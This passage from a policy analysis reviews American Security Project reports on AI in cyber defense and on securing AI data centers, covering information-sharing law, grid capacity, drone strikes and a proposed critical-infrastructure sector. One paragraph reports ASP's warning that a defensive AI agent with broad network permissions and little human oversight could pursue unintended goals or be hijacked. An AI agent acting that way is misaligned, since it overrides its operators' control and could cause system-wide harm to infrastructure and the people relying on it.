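### Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

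ASP's most optimistic claim is that defenders are "well-positioned to prevail" if they act quickly. Other researchers were less confident even before the report came out. *Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that AI had traditionally helped defenders but that the newest models might help attackers more, partly because of the growing cost of running the best models. ASP treats computing power as an advantage for defenders, but a water utility with a small security budget may not be able to afford much of it.

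*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that AI may help attackers with some tasks and defenders with others.

In June 2026, a group of experts convened by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that AI was likely to favor attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack takes. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the experts were cautiously optimistic about the longer term because, with enough investment, defenders could continuously find and fix flaws and respond to intrusions. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton found that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had adopted it for defense, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up*.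 Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

ASP's forecast depended on operators acting fast, so an early advantage for attackers does not refute it. But ASP gave no deadline and did not say how much AI defense would be enough, so the forecast is hard to test.

ASP also warns briefly that a defensive AI agent with broad permissions and little human oversight could have "catastrophic, system-wide consequences" if it became misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its operators did not intend. It adds that adversaries might hijack such tools. These risks are a serious problem for ASP's main proposal, because a defensive agent is most useful when it can change a whole network faster than people can check its work. ASP does not explain how operators should limit an agent's permissions or test it before relying on it.

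### Recommendations and reception

ASP made four main recommendations:

- Congress should renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats.
- Congress should give CISA more money and a permanent source of funding. ASP singles out CISA's programme for joint defense work with companies, which had recently lost $10 million.
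- The government should treat cloud networks as critical infrastructure, with the same oversight and protection as energy, health care and transportation. ASP made a related proposal for AI data centers in 2026.
- The government should encourage operators to use outside software services for stored data, but to keep vital operations on secure systems that they host themselves.

The last recommendation follows most directly from ASP's argument about the cloud. If operators separate their systems, a thief who breaks in to steal data cannot easily reach the controls of a power plant. None of the four recommendations directly helps operators buy AI defenses, although that is the report's central demand. The press release comes closer by calling for federal incentives for continuous threat monitoring. In their article, Nesheiwat and Manning also recommend affordable energy for data centers and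 more research cooperation between government, universities and start-ups.

The report seems to have attracted little independent attention. News sites and at least one blog republished the American Security Project's press release, but there is no sign that outside experts reviewed the download count. The government has not funded CISA as ASP advised. The White House has asked for deeper cuts to the agency, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that CISA now sends fewer alerts, which he blamed on a lack of staff and money.

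### What happened to the 2015 information-sharing law

The law lets companies share signs of a cyberattack with the government and with each other, with protection from some lawsuits, including antitrust cases. Congress gave it a ten-year limit, and it expired on September 30, 2025, two weeks before ASP's report.

Congress has since renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 only for short periods. The first renewal, on November 12, 2025, lasted until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). The law then lapsed again for several days. A funding bill of February 3 extended it to September 30 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*), and another temporary funding bill extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

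A long renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Paul wants the renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed two bills that would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. Trump administration officials have also asked for a simple extension.

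The annual defense bill could also renew the law. The House version includes a ten-year renewal but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's provision. Like ASP, they argued that AI makes the law more urgent because attackers can now exploit a flaw soon after someone discovers it. Industry had been warning about the law's expiry before ASP's report, so there is little reason to credit ASP with the campaign.

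The lapses seem to have done less damage than ASP's language suggested. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. He favors a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to update the law for AI. The update could cover, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers. As of early December 2026, the law was still in force but due to expire on December 11.

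## The 2026 report on protecting AI data centers

On June 23, 2026, the American Security Project published *Securing the Stack*, which Manning and four students wrote with graduate researchers at Columbia University. It argues that the United States now depends on AI data centers and should protect them as it protects power plants and water systems. The report documents the power shortage well. Its claim that no agency is responsible for data centers is overstated, and neither of its headline cost figures matches the source it cites.

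### Continuity of compute

"Compute" is the processing power that AI runs on. ASP uses "continuity of compute" to mean keeping AI data centers running through attacks and accidents. Federal agencies and infrastructure operators increasingly let AI make decisions, or base their own decisions on its output. If the data center running that AI fails, the services that rely on it can stop, along with any services that depend on them.

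According to the American Security Project (ASP), the federal government has more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. More than half of agencies are adopting AI agents. These figures show that the government uses AI for serious matters, but they don't show what happens when the AI goes offline. An agency loses little in a one-day outage if its staff can do the work themselves, and ASP gives no example of an agency that had to stop work because its AI was offline.

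One of the report's AI adoption figures is also doubtful. ASP writes that more than 90 percent of federal workers use AI or plan to, but the title of its source, a Google blog post, refers to nearly 90 percent of federal agencies, and an agency can use AI even if most of its staff do not.

Ordinary cloud outages provide better evidence. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April about an October 2025 outage in which an internal fault in one Amazon cloud region disrupted banks, payment apps, Delta Air Lines and AT&T. It lasted less than a day but may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market, so one failure can affect many customers. The outage supports ASP's argument about data centers in general, but not its claim that AI has made them more critical.

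### Insiders, suppliers and utilities

Someone who works in a data center could steal from it, damage its servers or plant malicious software. ASP notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Cloud companies that host federal systems must follow FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, but FedRAMP does not cover the private companies that run most critical infrastructure. In an industry survey, 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40 percent in 2024.

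American data centers also buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China. A manufacturer could hide a device for spying or sabotage in these products, although ASP does not report that anyone has found one in an American data center.

Attackers can also shut down a data center from outside by cutting off its water or power. The largest facilities use up to 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling, and many get it from small utilities with few computer specialists. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the systems of a power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to run the equipment by hand.

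ASP does not report that either intrusion affected a data center, and it acknowledges that there is little research on the security of the water systems data centers use. The danger is still plausible. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers from the law firm WilmerHale, cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already inside infrastructure networks, preparing for future attacks.

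Data centers can also endanger the power grid. According to ASP, hackers who controlled a data center's workload could suddenly raise or lower its power use by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures elsewhere on the grid.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. ASP calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to learn whether the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

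ASP does not describe how the strikes affected people nearby, although those effects best support its argument. Montgomery testified that one strike caused little disruption, but that another left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transportation, food delivery or financial services.

ASP worries that other countries will choose Chinese suppliers if American data centers attract attacks. It also notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to private American data centers abroad. But none of its recommendations addresses these overseas sites, and a new domestic sector would not protect them from drones. Montgomery thinks Russia and China are more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the United States itself.

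### Power shortage and spare capacity

Grid operators need more supply than they expect to use, to cope when power plants fail or demand jumps. PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves Pennsylvania, Virginia and other states. In December 2025, it failed for the first time to secure enough committed supply, falling about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve it needs for reliability in 2027 and 2028. Data centers accounted for about 97 percent of the projected growth in demand.

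The 6.6-gigawatt shortfall is more than one and a half times the 4 gigawatts that Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, now supplies to data centers. The missing power is part of PJM's safety margin, so blackouts become more likely when something else goes wrong. It does not mean that PJM expects to run that far short on a normal day. The 97 percent refers only to growth in demand. Homes, offices and factories still use a great deal of power, but their needs are barely rising.

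The gap could widen, since Dominion has committed to roughly 51 gigawatts of future data center demand, while ASP expects only about 9 gigawatts of new supply to start operating by 2030. Some of the planned data centers may never be built, but the industry shares ASP's concern. In Foley & Lardner's *Foley 2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), developers, providers and operators all named the availability and redundancy of energy as their greatest obstacle until 2030.

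The need for continuity of compute makes the shortage harder to solve, because a service can survive the loss of its data center only if it can run somewhere else. In a 2N design, the operator duplicates the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. A flood or an attack could destroy both copies if they share a site, so the most important services need a copy elsewhere in the region or hundreds of miles away.

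For example, a service that needs 100 megawatts would require two sites that can each draw 100 megawatts. The standby site may normally use less, but the grid must be able to supply the full 100 megawatts when the other site fails. Operators cannot easily rent the spare space because only about 1 percent of data center capacity is available.

ASP therefore wants more power plants as well as more data centers. Duplicating only the services that cannot stop would be cheaper. FedRAMP already takes this approach for federal systems, basing the required redundancy on how quickly each service must recover. ASP notes that commercial data centers have no such rule, but it does not estimate how much duplication essential services would need.

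### The gap in the law and ASP's remedies

National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024, names 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Each has a responsible federal agency that helps owners identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. AI data centers are not among the 16. ASP concludes that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to them, coordinating with the industry and leading a national response.

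That wording closely follows a statement by Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the April hearing. But Ogles said only that the current framework does "not clearly answer" which agency is responsible, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Montgomery told the same hearing that data centers fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under the communications sector, and CISA is responsible for both. ASP itself writes later in the report that data centers fall under several sectors. The real gap is that nobody outside CISA knows how it handles data centers. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015.

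ASP proposes several remedies:

- The president should amend or replace NSM-22 to make AI data centers the seventeenth sector, under CISA. The sector would include only the largest and most strategic facilities.
- CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology should publish minimum security standards that reflect a site's size, the sensitivity of its work, and its effect on shared power and water.
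- Data centers should report attacks under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, and Congress should permanently replace the 2015 information-sharing law.
- A permanent body led by CISA should bring together the agencies for water, energy, communications and data centers. It would map how these systems depend on each other and run joint exercises.
- Washington should speed up permits for power projects, and give CISA more money and staff.

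The coordinating body follows most directly from ASP's evidence, because the intrusions described in the report happened at utilities. Creating a data center sector would do little for a water utility with no security staff. The call for faster permits is the least developed remedy. ASP's detailed recommendations do not name a permit rule to change, and ASP concedes that federal law cannot override state utility commissions or local zoning. Davidson (2026), in *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*, reported partisan splits over faster permits at a House hearing in February, where Republicans seemed ready to go ahead.

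### The $500 billion and $2 billion figures

ASP writes that by 2030 the country needs at least $500 billion more for AI computing than current projections, and $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses. For the $500 billion, it cites the consulting firm Bain & Company's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), which estimates that building enough data centers for expected demand would cost about $500 billion every year. ASP turned this yearly total into an addition to what companies already plan to spend.

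Bain's estimate also concerns ordinary demand, not spare sites for emergencies. The gap Bain identifies is in revenue. According to Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025), the industry would be $800 billion a year short of the sales it needs to pay for the data centers. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* estimates that companies are already planning $2.3 trillion of North American projects, of which $492 billion is under construction. The country may need more computing capacity than this for security, but Bain does not estimate how much.

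The $2 billion figure has no visible basis. ASP cites *How Much Does a Data Center Cost?*, a guide for Canadian companies from the property adviser Encor Advisors. The guide does not estimate what any country should spend on cyber or physical defenses. The closest figure it gives is a forecast that Canada's market for rented data center space will reach $2.11 billion by 2030.

### The case against a new sector

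Critics of a seventeenth sector for data centers can argue that CISA already has the authority it needs. Montgomery asked Congress to require CISA to explain how data centers fit into the existing sectors, so that lawmakers could judge whether data centers need stronger support. He wants a seventeenth sector for space systems, but opposes giving its lead agency regulatory powers because another layer of rules would probably add inefficiency rather than security.

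Designating an industry as critical infrastructure does not have to mean regulating it. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that designation opens access to federal services such as threat intelligence and help after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that it gives an industry special status. ASP also wants minimum standards but does not say who would enforce them. Hayden predicted a turf war over which agency should lead on AI security, since the Commerce and Treasury Departments have taken larger roles in AI policy.

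CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to move away from treating whole industries as critical and instead protect the specific systems whose failure would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Andersen does not consider AI itself critical infrastructure, but thinks the data centers behind it "probably" are.

The strongest objection is that CISA may be too weak to take on another sector. It is already responsible for nine sectors, and Montgomery testified that it was operating at less than half its capacity. The agency did not replace its chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It also initially lacked access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies had it. ASP asks for more staff and money for CISA, but its plan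 would give the agency the new sector, the standards and the coordinating body at once. If the money does not come, the new sector could be created but get little support from CISA.

### Other proposals from 2026

Some industry witnesses and experts had already supported a separate sector at the April hearing, CyberScoop reported. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposed a much broader sector that would include data centers, AI models, chips and the systems that deliver AI to customers. The nonprofit argues that many services depend on a few models, so a flaw in one model could spread to all the services that use it. Guards and backup power would not prevent such a flaw from spreading.

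ASP also lists four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector: its members must provide a common function, their failure must cause severe national harm, existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must benefit from closer coordination. ASP does not apply these tests. Large data centers would probably pass the first two, but ASP would need to show why CISA's existing responsibilities for information technology and communications are not enough.

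ASP's narrower sector is easier to apply, because it is easier to decide whether a building belongs to it than whether a piece of software does. It also fits Andersen's view that data centers are critical but AI is not. The broader proposal covers more of the ways AI can fail. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) focuses instead on the process for finding, disclosing and fixing flaws in cloud systems, which it judges inadequate for AI. A seventeenth sector would not necessarily improve that process.

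### Whether the standards fit ASP's earlier warning

In 2025, ASP warned that broad rules deter investment and favor large companies. *Securing the Stack* similarly argues that overlapping regulations slow data center construction and concentrate the market in a few firms. It argues that replacing state and sector rules with a single federal framework would reduce the obstacles companies face.

This is consistent in principle, and limiting the sector to the largest sites matches Manning's earlier advice to put demanding conditions only on the largest firms. But ASP does not propose repealing any existing rule or overriding state law. Unless Congress does one of these, companies would have to follow the new standards in addition to the old ones, as ASP warned.

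### Developments since June 2026

There is no sign that the president or Congress has created a seventeenth sector. The administration had announced a review of critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22, before ASP's report. In July, the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, which lets CISA quickly bring companies and agencies together to discuss new threats. Hayden told Johnson that it also allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors. This could bring large data center operators under CISA without a new sector.

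CISA was also finalizing its incident reporting rule in September and was close to filling hundreds of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). However, it was looking for general security experts rather than advisers on particular sectors (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). That makes a specialized data center team less likely.

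Other decisions have left CISA with a smaller role in AI than ASP wanted. Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. The White House left the agency out of its AI task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November. That month the Senate scheduled a hearing for Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive whom President Trump had nominated to lead CISA. He would take over an agency that has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump, according to McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

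One of the protections ASP cites is the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, which set security requirements for federal agencies' own data centers. ASP doesn't mention that the law was about to expire. Four days before ASP's report, Udinmwen (2026), in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*, warned that it would soon lapse with no replacement in sight.

*Securing the Stack* seems to have had little influence so far. There is no sign that anyone in Congress, the administration or another research group has cited it.
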